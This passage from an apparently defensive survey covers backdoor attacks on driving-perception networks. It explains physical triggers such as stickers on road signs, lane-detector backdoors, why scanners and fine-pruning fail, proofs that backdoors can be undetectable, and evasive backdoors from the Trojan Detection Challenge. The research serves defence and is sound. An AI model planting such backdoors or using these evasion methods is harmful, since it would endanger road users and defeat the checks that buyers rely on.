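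Wenger and colleagues also blurred and compressed the test photographs and added noise to them. The larger triggers, the sunglasses and the bandana, still worked when these changes had noticeably lowered the model's accuracy on clean images. For some smaller triggers, the attack's success rate fell along with the model's accuracy. Simple blurring is therefore unlikely to disable a physical trigger without also making it harder for a model to recognize signs.

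### Repairs on three collections of signs

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FRBAT*, tested repairs on classifiers for German, Belgian and Chinese traffic signs. The trigger was a marking visible only under certain lighting, so someone inspecting a sign might not see it. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the backdoored models. After ordinary fine-tuning with 5% of the clean images, the attack success rate was still above 85% on all three datasets.

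The table gives the attack success rate and then the clean accuracy after each of three other repairs. I-BAU is a form of adversarial fine-tuning from 2021.

| Repair | German signs (GTSRB) | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5%, 93.2% | 95.3%, 97.0% | 97.5%, 65.8% |
| Attention distillation (NAD) | 89.4%, 94.7% | 91.2%, 97.1% | 98.6%, 63.7% |
| I-BAU | 12.1%, 94.5% | 82.0%, 94.2% | 85.7%, 43.7% |
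| FT-SAM | 0.5%, 95.5% | 93.9%, 95.1% | 76.7%, 59.7% |

FT-SAM worked well on German signs but did almost nothing on Belgian signs, so a car maker that tested it only on German signs would overestimate its protection. Fine-pruning failed on the German signs but greatly reduced attack success on the other two datasets after removing more than 100 neurons.

Dataset size may explain some of this. The Belgian collection is much smaller than GTSRB, so the same percentage of it yields fewer clean images, and FT-SAM restores fewer correct labels when clean images are scarce. The Chinese model was also inaccurate before any repair. These tests apparently used digitally added markings. The outdoor tests of the trigger included no defence and took place at 1 to 4 metres, much closer than a moving car is when it has to recognise a sign.

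### Outdoor tests of object detectors

In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) filmed real triggers from moving vehicles. They studied several detector architectures and two tasks, finding traffic signs and finding cars.

Doan and colleagues' dataset contains 44 videos with more than 32,000 frames. A phone on the dashboard filmed roadside signs from 10 to 60 metres away while the car travelled at 30 to 80 km/h, in direct sun and in shade. A drone about 20 metres up filmed the cars. The triggers included a Post-it and a flower sticker, and some videos had no trigger. In the sign videos, the Post-it appeared at the top of the sign, at the bottom or beside it.

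Doan and colleagues filmed "give way" signs that the detector classified as 110 km/h limits. In their other videos, it failed to detect stop signs.

The study concludes that the defences it examined are "ill-equipped" to protect object detectors against such attacks. It also found that poisoning the training data with digitally inserted triggers, the usual method in research, did not produce backdoors that worked well in the real world, though another form of poisoning did. In face recognition, by contrast, Wenger and colleagues found that models trained with digitally inserted sunglasses or scarves responded to the real objects about as well.

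This difference affects how to interpret tests of scanners and filters for object detectors. If researchers plant a backdoor with digital patches and test the defence on digital patches, the backdoor may rarely work on a road. A defence could do well against it and still miss a backdoor that survives changes in distance and light. Dunnett and colleagues came closest to showing a successful outdoor defence when they tested their repaired detectors on photographs of signs with real stickers.

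Video helps show whether errors persist from one frame to the next, which separate photographs cannot. A car takes about 2.3 seconds to go from 60 metres to 10 metres from a sign at 80 km/h, and 6 seconds at 30 km/h. At 30 frames a second, that is roughly 70 to 180 images of the same sticker. Researchers should therefore report results for each video as well as for each frame. There are only 44 videos, so there is also much less evidence than one might assume from the number of frames.

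*Phantom* describes a backdoor triggered by interactions between objects, which breaks the assumption that a trigger is a fixed pattern. The backdoor remained effective in physical settings and under existing defences.

### Why lane detection needs different defences

A lane detector finds the boundaries of the lanes in a road image. For an image *s*, it returns a list

*M*(*s*) = [*l*₁, …, *l*ₙ]

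in which each *l*ᵢ is a set of points along one boundary. Some detectors decide for each pixel whether it lies on a boundary. Others choose a position in each row of the image, fit a polynomial curve, or adjust lines from a prepared set. A backdoor can shift a boundary, turn it or make it disappear.

Lane detectors and complete driving models do not output a label for the whole image. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, point out that Neural Cleanse needs a target class to search for and STRIP needs a predicted class to compare across blended images, so neither applies. Activation clustering and spectral signatures have a similar problem because they begin by grouping the training images by label.

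Fine-tuning and pruning still apply, since they need only the network and some clean images. Methods that examine or alter the image without using the network's output also still apply.

#### Measuring a wrong curve

A label is either right or wrong, but a curve can be slightly wrong. The usual measure counts a predicted point as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true one. To measure attack success, researchers make the same count against the boundaries that the attacker wanted:

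attack success = matching points / all points in the attacker's version

This number does not fall to zero when a backdoor stops working. If the attacker moves two of four boundaries, a correct prediction still matches the other two and scores about 50%.

Han and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the angle between the true and predicted directions of travel. If *u* points from the car to the centre of the true lane ahead and *v* to the centre of the predicted one, the angle is

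α = arccos(*u* · *v* / (|*u*||*v*|))

A car heading 5 degrees off course will be about 1.7 metres to the side after 20 metres, roughly half a lane's width. The angle is a better measure of the danger than a count that includes lanes the car is not using.

#### How much the road weakens a fixed trigger

In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a digital trigger under changes that might occur on a road. The table shows results for LaneATT, a widely used lane detector, with a fixed white square as the trigger.

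| Change to the trigger or scene | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 93.9% |
| Viewpoint | 85.6% |
| Shape | 84.2% |
| Rain | 81.5% |
| Sunlight | 76.8% |
| Snow | 71.4% |
| Size | 62.9% |
| Position | 53.4% |
| Shadow | 52.3% |

The last two figures probably mean that the backdoor had no effect. In another detector, which never learned this backdoor properly, attack success was about 53% under every condition, including the unchanged one.

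Moving or shading the square was therefore enough to stop the attack. But a manufacturer cannot rely on this, because a trigger planted to tolerate such changes had an average success rate of 83% to 95% across the four detectors tested.

### Defences tried on lane detectors

#### Pruning and fine-tuning

Han and colleagues pruned two backdoored versions of SCNN, a lane detector that classifies each pixel. Removing the backdoor would have raised accuracy on triggered images towards the accuracy on clean ones, but it fell in both versions. In one, removing 250 of the 1,024 neurons in the pruned layer lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 69.5% on triggered images and from 94.4% to 92.5% on clean ones. With 400 neurons removed, accuracy was 63.4% on triggered images and 77.7% on clean ones. In the other version, accuracy on triggered images fell from 69.6% to 52.6%.

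Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar result with LaneATT, pruning a layer of 512 neurons:

| Neurons removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| 50 | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 79.3% | 83.9% |
| 125 | 30.1% | 62.4% |
| 200 | 0% | 7.0% |

Fine-pruning reduced attack success on the lane detector only as the detector stopped finding lanes at all. The method's developers had found it more effective in their tests on the object detector for traffic signs.

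Fine-tuning LaneATT on clean images for 50 passes lowered attack success by 7.4%, to about 87%. Measured attack success would be about 53% even if the backdoor failed, so fine-tuning removed less than a fifth of the backdoor's effect. Zhang and colleagues appear to have used the whole clean dataset, which a buyer would not have.

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) repeated these tests on CULane, a dataset of busier urban scenes. Fine-tuning for 50 passes lowered attack success from 74.2% to 63.7%. Removing 50 neurons left it at 73.7%. Removing 400 neurons lowered it to 15.9% but also reduced clean accuracy from 74.2% to 21.2%.

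These three studies found that the simplest repairs do not work on lane detectors. None of them reported results for FT-SAM, SAU or other newer repairs. The newer methods would need changes before they could be used on lane detectors, because most of them look for errors that lead to a wrong class.

*A multi dimensional collaborative strategy* (2026) comes closer to such a method. It trains lane detectors on adversarial examples and reports that their accuracy on CULane is on average 27.3% higher than that of undefended models. However, it targets attacks on untampered networks, and resistance to those attacks does not show that it would remove a planted backdoor.

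#### Looking for the trigger in the image

The 2025 study tested three forensic tools designed to recognise edited or computer-generated pictures, citing a lack of backdoor detectors made for lane detection. All three were more than 90% accurate on ordinary images. The best one detected 59% of the poisoned CULane images with one kind of trigger, but fewer than 3% of those with a more natural-looking kind. If it also wrongly flagged 3% of clean images, it would do no better than random guessing on the second kind.

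The same study asked Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes both images and text, to find anything unusual in 100 poisoned images. It flagged 6% when the trigger was a traffic cone and 3% when it was mud. The main difficulty is probably that a cone or a patch of mud is normal on a road and acts as a trigger only in the backdoored network, so newer models may still miss it even if they recognise objects better.

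Han and colleagues tried a median filter, which removes isolated dots by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The poisoned images looked clean and correctly annotated at full size, and showed the trigger only after the training software had shrunk them. The filtered images still contained the trigger. Developers should therefore inspect training images at the size the network receives as well as at full size. Han and colleagues suggest comparing the two versions automatically but did not test how well this works.

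#### Tests on vehicles

The researchers in all three studies tested the defences on stored images. Their physical tests of backdoored lane detectors included no defence. Han and colleagues used two unmanned vehicles on real roads, Zhang and colleagues used a small robot car indoors at 1 km/h, and the researchers in the 2025 study photographed cones at four closed-road sites.

A vehicle test can show how steering errors develop over time, which a test on stored images cannot. Each error changes the camera's position and therefore the next image, so a small error may shrink or grow. A defence that leaves the model wrong on a quarter of frames might still keep the car in its lane if the errors are scattered.

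Such a test needs a comparison without the trigger, because the robot car left its lane in 5% to 10% of runs (one or two out of 20) even on a clean road. The test would also need many runs. If a repaired car stayed in its lane in all 20, the true rate of lane departures could still be as high as 14%.

### Complete driving models

A car combines several perception tasks, and some newer systems use a single network for most or all of them.

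#### Segmentation and sensor fusion

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as road, pavement or pedestrian. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, lists a study on both attacks and defences for this task, *Object-Free Backdoor Attack and Defense on Semantic Segmentation*. The pruning results for SCNN, which treats lane detection as a segmentation task, suggest that pruning may be a poor way to repair segmentation networks. This evidence is weak for networks that label a whole scene, because it comes from a single network that marks only lane boundaries.

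Sensor fusion combines camera images with data from other sensors, often lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A flat sticker hardly changes the shape that lidar measures, so a separate lidar detector could still detect a pedestrian whom a backdoored camera detector misses. A single network trained on both inputs may offer less protection, since it could learn to respond to a trigger in the camera image regardless of the lidar measurements.

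#### End-to-end driving

An end-to-end driving network turns camera images directly into steering and speed commands or a planned path. Like a lane detector, it has no target class for Neural Cleanse to search for. A tester also has to decide how large a steering error counts as a successful attack, and that threshold may make a defence look better or worse.

The defence tests described above cover classifiers, object detectors and lane detectors. They do not show how the same methods would perform on fused or end-to-end models, though other studies may have tested those models.

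#### Vision-language models

Vision-language driving models process images and text together and may explain a scene in words as well as plan a path. The available defence results come from general vision-language models, not driving models.

*CBV* (2026) tested two defences on backdoored vision-language models. Pruning up to 10% of the neurons began to reduce the model's ordinary performance but did not weaken the backdoor. TIJO, a form of trigger inversion that reconstructs image and text triggers together, detected only about 30% of the backdoors. The paper attributes the low detection rate to the trigger's complexity, which makes it harder to reconstruct than a simple patch. Neural Cleanse and K-Arm have the same weakness in classifiers.

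Many pruning methods may also be unsuitable for vision-language models, most of which are built on transformers. Dunnett and colleagues note that most pruning methods remove channels from convolutional networks and do not extend cleanly to transformers.

Run-time defences do not require finding the backdoor in the weights. In *PurMM*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues propose purifying suspicious inputs using the model's attention, which indicates how much emphasis the model gives to each part of the input. The method is for general models that a developer has fine-tuned for a particular field, as a car maker might do for driving. The car maker would then face the risk of poisoned driving data in addition to any backdoor already in the original model.

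In a car, such a method would also have to meet the same limits on delay and false alarms as filters for sign classifiers. TrustVLA runs a heavier check only after an alarm. This suits a robot arm better than a car, because the arm can usually stop and wait for the result but a car on a motorway cannot.

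## What can be guaranteed against an attacker who knows the defence

In many of the experiments described so far, a defence worked until somebody designed an attack against it. Detection rates on known attacks are therefore weak evidence of how well a defence will work against an attacker who has studied it. A proof can provide stronger evidence, within its assumptions. Researchers have tried to use proofs to settle whether an attacker can always hide a backdoor, whether a defender can limit the harm without finding it, and whether a defender can remove it without finding it. These questions need separate answers, since a backdoor that nobody can find might still be removable.

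### Backdoors that no scanner can find

The backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* come with a secret key. Whoever holds the key can take any input and change it slightly so that the model's answer flips. Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model *h*′ from a model *h* that an honest trainer would have produced. For every test *A* that outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean", the difference

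|P(*A*(*h*′) = 1) − P(*A*(*h*) = 1)|

must be negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model. In the terms used for the TrojAI trials, every efficient scanner would have a ROC-AUC of practically 0.5.

The strength of this guarantee depends on what the scanner may see. Under black-box undetectability, it can only submit inputs and read the labels, like the operator of a sealed unit. Under white-box undetectability, it also has the architecture and every weight. The paper proves three results:

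| Models covered | What the scanner may see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Labels only | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier feature networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Worst-case lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Sparse PCA or planted clique is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on such functions. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular, high-dimensional grid of points. Sparse PCA and planted clique involve finding a faint pattern hidden in random data.

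The first result covers road-sign classifiers of any depth. A buyer with the weights might notice something odd in the network, but could not efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, so trigger inversion would fail.

The white-box results cover much simpler models than those used in cars. In the simpler models, the first layer has random weights and training adjusts only the output layer. Training a deep network normally adjusts every layer, and the paper leaves open whether the backdoors would survive that.

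An undetectable backdoor can also be weak. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the key can find stronger adversarial examples in the Fourier feature networks than the key provides. The backdoor in these networks therefore gives its owner no advantage over an ordinary attacker.

Their own theorem covers deep networks under three conditions:

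- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input values into *m*.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values.

For these networks, the difference in the formula above is at most about √(*m*/*n*), apart from logarithmic factors, even for a scanner with unlimited computing time. However, this backdoor lets its owner alter an image heavily while barely changing the network's output. That alone does not make the network misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

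Bogdanov and colleagues also list two constructions from 2026 for more practical image classifiers. One comes with a proof, based on sparse PCA, that efficient scanners cannot detect it in pre-trained models. The theorems are getting closer to covering the networks used on roads, but they do not show that, in every network, an attacker can hide a backdoor from a buyer who has the weights.

#### Verifying the training

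A customer who cannot check a trained model for backdoors might instead verify how it was trained. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* discusses cryptographic protocols with which a trainer can prove that it ran an agreed procedure on agreed data. The customer would also have to supply the random numbers used in training, or help generate them, because the paper's white-box backdoors require tampering only with those numbers. Training with such a proof requires considerably more computation from the trainer than training alone.

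This approach suits a car maker that rents computing power and knows exactly how it wants its model trained. It is much harder to apply when the supplier also provides the expertise, because then there is no agreed procedure to check.

### Attackers who can only poison the data

The undetectability theorems assume the attacker controls the training or the finished model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker has less power if the model can learn the rule for recognising a trigger only from the labels of the training examples.

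Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if image *x* contains the trigger and 0 if not. Training on poisoned data produces a model that behaves differently when *V*(*x*) is 1, so the training procedure has learned *V* from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure to learn *V* too. If *V* is too complex for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker cannot install the backdoor by poisoning.

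The defender needs examples of triggered images, which a buyer does not have before delivery. Investigators might collect some after a series of incidents. They could then reconstruct the general rule, such as "any yellow square on the lower half of a sign", instead of blocking stickers one at a time. Kaneko stresses that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting or removing a backdoor. The experiments used language models, though the proof applies to any architecture. The proof does not cover attackers who also optimise the training images.

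### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender who cannot find a backdoor in the model could still recognise its trigger at run time. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model *f* and a distribution of images.
2. Chance selects one image *x*\* from that distribution as the trigger.
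3. The attacker builds a backdoored model *f*\* of the same class. It differs from *f* on at most a share ε of images, but it does differ on *x*\*.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary image or *f*\* with the trigger, each with a probability of 50%, and must say which.

The defender can read the weights and collect further random images, but only the suspect model labels them. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

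max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor and *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of images that models of this class can label in every possible combination. The defence works if the backdoor changes far fewer than one image in *d*.

A rarer backdoor is easier to catch because the defender predicts the incoming image's label from other images, and a rare backdoor leaves nearly all of those unaffected. Suppose *d* is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. A prediction based on about 100,000 images is wrong at most 1% of the time, but there is up to a 10% chance that the sample includes an image the backdoor affects. The defender therefore repeats the prediction with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, which almost eliminates errors caused by affected images in the sample. If the majority disagrees with the model's label, the defender rejects the incoming image.

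A network with millions of weights can have a VC dimension in the millions, so the backdoor would have to affect far less than one image in a million. Computing time is another obstacle. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for every class of models that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Assuming a strong form of cryptographic obfuscation, which hides how a program works, they also proved that no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes practical neural networks. This second result concerns the class as a whole, so it does not show that any particular road-sign network is indefensible.

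When all inputs are equally likely, the defence for decision trees of polynomial size takes no longer than running the tree once. Defence can therefore be easier than learning, at least for simple models.

The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. On a road, the attacker chooses the sticker that acts as the trigger, so the positive results don't cover this case.

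### The cryptographic assumptions after autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems found new attacks on cryptography, including some on lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) examined a new quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient, in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The same work found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG considers the evidence for their security stronger than before. The theorem on Fourier features assumes only that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard, so the algorithm does not undermine it.

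Other attacks follow from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives one that takes less than exponential time but more than any polynomial. This attack does not contradict the undetectability theorems, which rule out only polynomial-time scanners.

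In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the newer US post-quantum standards are not affected. The black-box theorem needs only some one-way function to exist, so it can still hold if particular schemes fail. None of the disclosure documents discusses sparse PCA, planted clique or obfuscation.

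### Limiting the harm by voting

A certified defence comes with a proof that a stated amount of tampering cannot change the model's answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) obtains such a proof by dividing the training data:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training image to one of *k* groups, based only on the image itself.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. All *k* models vote on each new image, and the label with the most votes wins.

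A poisoned image added to the data goes into only one group, so it can corrupt only one model. Suppose that, of 50 models classifying a sign, 31 vote "stop", 12 vote "speed limit" and seven vote for other labels. Each vote an attacker switches from "stop" to "speed limit" narrows the 19-vote gap by two. After nine switches, "stop" still wins by 22 to 21. A tenth would reverse the result, so this label is safe against nine added images, whatever they contain.

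The guarantee can cover fewer images if the attacker alters existing ones, because an altered image may move to another group and affect both the group it leaves and the one it joins. In that case, the guarantee covers only four altered images.

Real attacks can use many more. One per cent of GTSRB's training set is about 390 images. Even the attack on 80 km/h signs that poisoned 2% of a single class would need 40 images in a class of 2,000. Fifty models can't guarantee a label against 40 added images even if they all agree, because 25 changed votes are enough for a tie.

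| Added images to tolerate | Models needed, if all agree | Training images per model | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 19 | about 2,050 | 48 |
| 40 | 81 | about 480 | 11 |
| 390 | 781 | about 50 | 1 |

These are the smallest numbers of models that could work on GTSRB, which has 43 classes. Models trained on so few images would often disagree, and the guarantee would shrink. A certified result for road signs is therefore meaningful only if it includes both the number of poisoned images tolerated and the share of signs that keep a correct label at that number.

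Every model must also process every image. At the 35 milliseconds per sign mentioned earlier, 50 models running one after another would take 1.75 seconds.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) adds that defences of this kind can't account for triggers. Each certificate applies to one exact image, so a certificate for a photograph of a clean stop sign does not cover the same sign with a sticker, on which the models may vote differently. A car could recount the votes for each sign it encounters, but a wide margin would show only that limited poisoning had not changed the label, not that the label was correct. The 2024 paper proposes a single-model certificate that accounts for triggers, though it considers smaller models than voting can handle.

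If the developer trusts the images and doubts only the labels, each model can learn from all the images but use only its own group's labels. *Deep Partition Aggregation* reports substantially better guarantees for this version. An earlier method, which randomises the training labels, had a clean accuracy below 60% on handwritten digits. For most test images, it could not guarantee the correct label against 200 wrong training labels.

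### Limiting the harm by adding noise

In randomised smoothing, the car makes many copies of the incoming image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and averages the results. If a trigger changes the image only slightly, the noisy copies with and without it look much the same, so the averages must be close.

Suppose the noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the trigger moves the image by a distance *r*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The average probability of any class can then change by at most

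2Φ(*r*/2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This holds for any classifier, however maliciously somebody trained it.

The limit is useful for faint triggers but not for stickers. In a 32-by-32-pixel image with three colour values per pixel, each on a scale from 0 to 1, a faint pattern that changes every value by 0.01 moves the image by 0.55. To keep the change in probability below 0.5, σ has to be at least 0.41, which is already heavy noise. A four-by-four-pixel sticker that changes its 48 values by 0.5 moves the image by 3.5, so σ has to be about 2.6, or two and a half times the whole brightness range, which would make any sign unreadable.

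*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* includes a theorem on smoothing whose guarantee has the same weakness. An attacker who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor with a trigger too large for that noise to remove. The theorem also shows that smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly if the true labels change smoothly from one image to the next. A defender can measure this loss of accuracy on clean images.

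Smoothing guarantees only that similar images get similar answers. An attacker can make the model wrong on an image and all those similar to it, and the average of the model's answers over those images will then be wrong as well.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this problem by querying the model on random inputs far from the input of interest. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without one needing to see them. Two of them had also worked on the undetectability theorems.

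The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, so results wrap around after 99, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 20, and has the program compute 7 + 20 and 5 − 20, which gives 27 and 85. The program then adds these to get 12. Each of the three calculations uses random numbers, so each is wrong only about 15% of the time, even if somebody has sabotaged the program's answer to 7 + 5. The final result is therefore wrong at most 45% of the time. The user repeats the procedure with other random numbers and takes the most common result.

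A backdoored model is accurate on most inputs and wrong on a few that the attacker has chosen. If the true labels follow a known kind of rule, the defender can work out the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers to random ones. For example, a linear rule *g* satisfies *g*(*a* + *b*) = *g*(*a*) + *g*(*b*), so the defender can split the input into random parts that each look ordinary and add up the model's answers.

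Goldwasser and colleagues proved results for three kinds of rule:

| True labels are close to | What the defender obtains |
|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function | A complete clean model |
| A linear function | A clean answer for one input at a time |
| A polynomial function | A clean answer for one input at a time |

A Fourier-heavy function is one in which a few simple patterns of the inputs account for much of the output. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs.

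The defender doesn't need the model's weights, and the model only has to be accurate on average, which a buyer can test. The security guarantee is that the cleaned answers are essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. These answers are accurate on average but may be wrong for some inputs. A car might still misread some signs, but an attacker could no longer choose which ones.

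The assumptions concern the true labels, and road signs do not appear to satisfy them. Whether a photograph shows a stop sign is not close to a linear or simple polynomial function of its pixels, and nobody knows how to split the photograph into random road scenes whose labels add up to its own. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that some assumption about the data is unavoidable, and they call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models. For now, a car maker has to rely on the heuristic removal methods, which have no such guarantee.

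### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The theorems do not establish how hard it is to hide a backdoor in an ordinary deep network. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition that tested this. Some teams built scanners, while others built backdoored networks designed to evade scanners.

In one competition to build evasive backdoors, entrants had to submit 200 networks that recognised handwritten digits, each with an attack success rate above 97%. The organisers ran three scanners on the networks and used the highest ROC-AUC as the score. The score was 0.94 for ordinary backdoors, 0.74 for an evasive method that the organisers supplied as a baseline, and 0.49 for the winning team, which is no better than guessing. The evasive backdoors violated the assumption that a backdoored network differs measurably from a clean one.

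In the final round, the organisers used the runner-up's method, which had scored 0.53, to produce 1,000 new networks, half of them backdoored. The scanner teams then tried to identify the backdoored ones. The table compares the final round with the main detection track, which covered digits, two sets of general photographs and GTSRB road signs. MNTD is a scanner trained on labelled networks.

| Scanner | Main track, ROC-AUC | Final round, ROC-AUC |
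|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.737 | 0.603 |
| MNTD | 0.634 | 0.498 |
| ABS | 0.629 | 0.490 |
| Best competitor | 0.9998 | 1.0000 |

Two teams detected the evasive backdoors perfectly and a third scored 0.997, while established scanners did little better than chance. The backdoors had been hidden only from particular scanners, which is a far weaker property than being hidden from all efficient scanners. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that stronger scanners may still find backdoors that evade existing ones.

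That conclusion is less reassuring for a buyer, who usually lacks the labelled networks that the competitors could learn from. The evasive networks also classified only digits, whereas the main track included vision transformers that classified road signs. The main track's backdoors were already harder to detect than ordinary ones.

Finding a backdoor was much easier than describing it. In separate tracks on networks known to be backdoored, the best team identified the target class 98.6% of the time, but its reconstructions of the trigger's position and shape overlapped the real trigger by an average of only 28.4% (intersection over union).

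### Hiding a backdoor or making it survive repair

An attacker who knows about both scanners and repairs has to get past both. *Pick your Poison* argues that these aims conflict when the attacker can only poison the data, because poisoning more images makes the backdoor more likely to survive repair but also easier to detect.

The paper's repair method trains the suspect model to stay accurate on trusted images while making its internal activations as different as possible from those of a frozen copy of the original. The method stopped all the attacks tested on CIFAR-10 with trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, and all those tested on ImageNet with 2.5%. It reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points. The tests covered six poisoning attacks, none of them on road signs.

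The paper also uses the repaired model for detection. Its scanner searches for patterns to which the suspect and repaired models respond differently. A planted trigger should work mainly on the suspect model, whereas a natural trigger tends to work on both, so this search should reduce false alarms from natural triggers.

Making a backdoor harder to detect does not always make it easier to remove. In BackdoorBench's fine-tuning tests, the more lightly poisoned models were harder to repair, so using little poison can help the attacker both avoid detection and keep the backdoor through repair if the defender chooses a weak repair method. Model size also matters, since *Pick your Poison* found that backdoors in larger models were easier to detect but harder to remove.

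Attackers who control the weights can largely escape the conflict. In the paper's experiments, their backdoors were harder both to detect and to repair than those of attackers who only poisoned the data. As an extreme example, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but never changes under gradient descent, the basis of fine-tuning. A buyer would have good reason to be suspicious of a model that did not respond to fine-tuning at all, but could not use fine-tuning to repair it.
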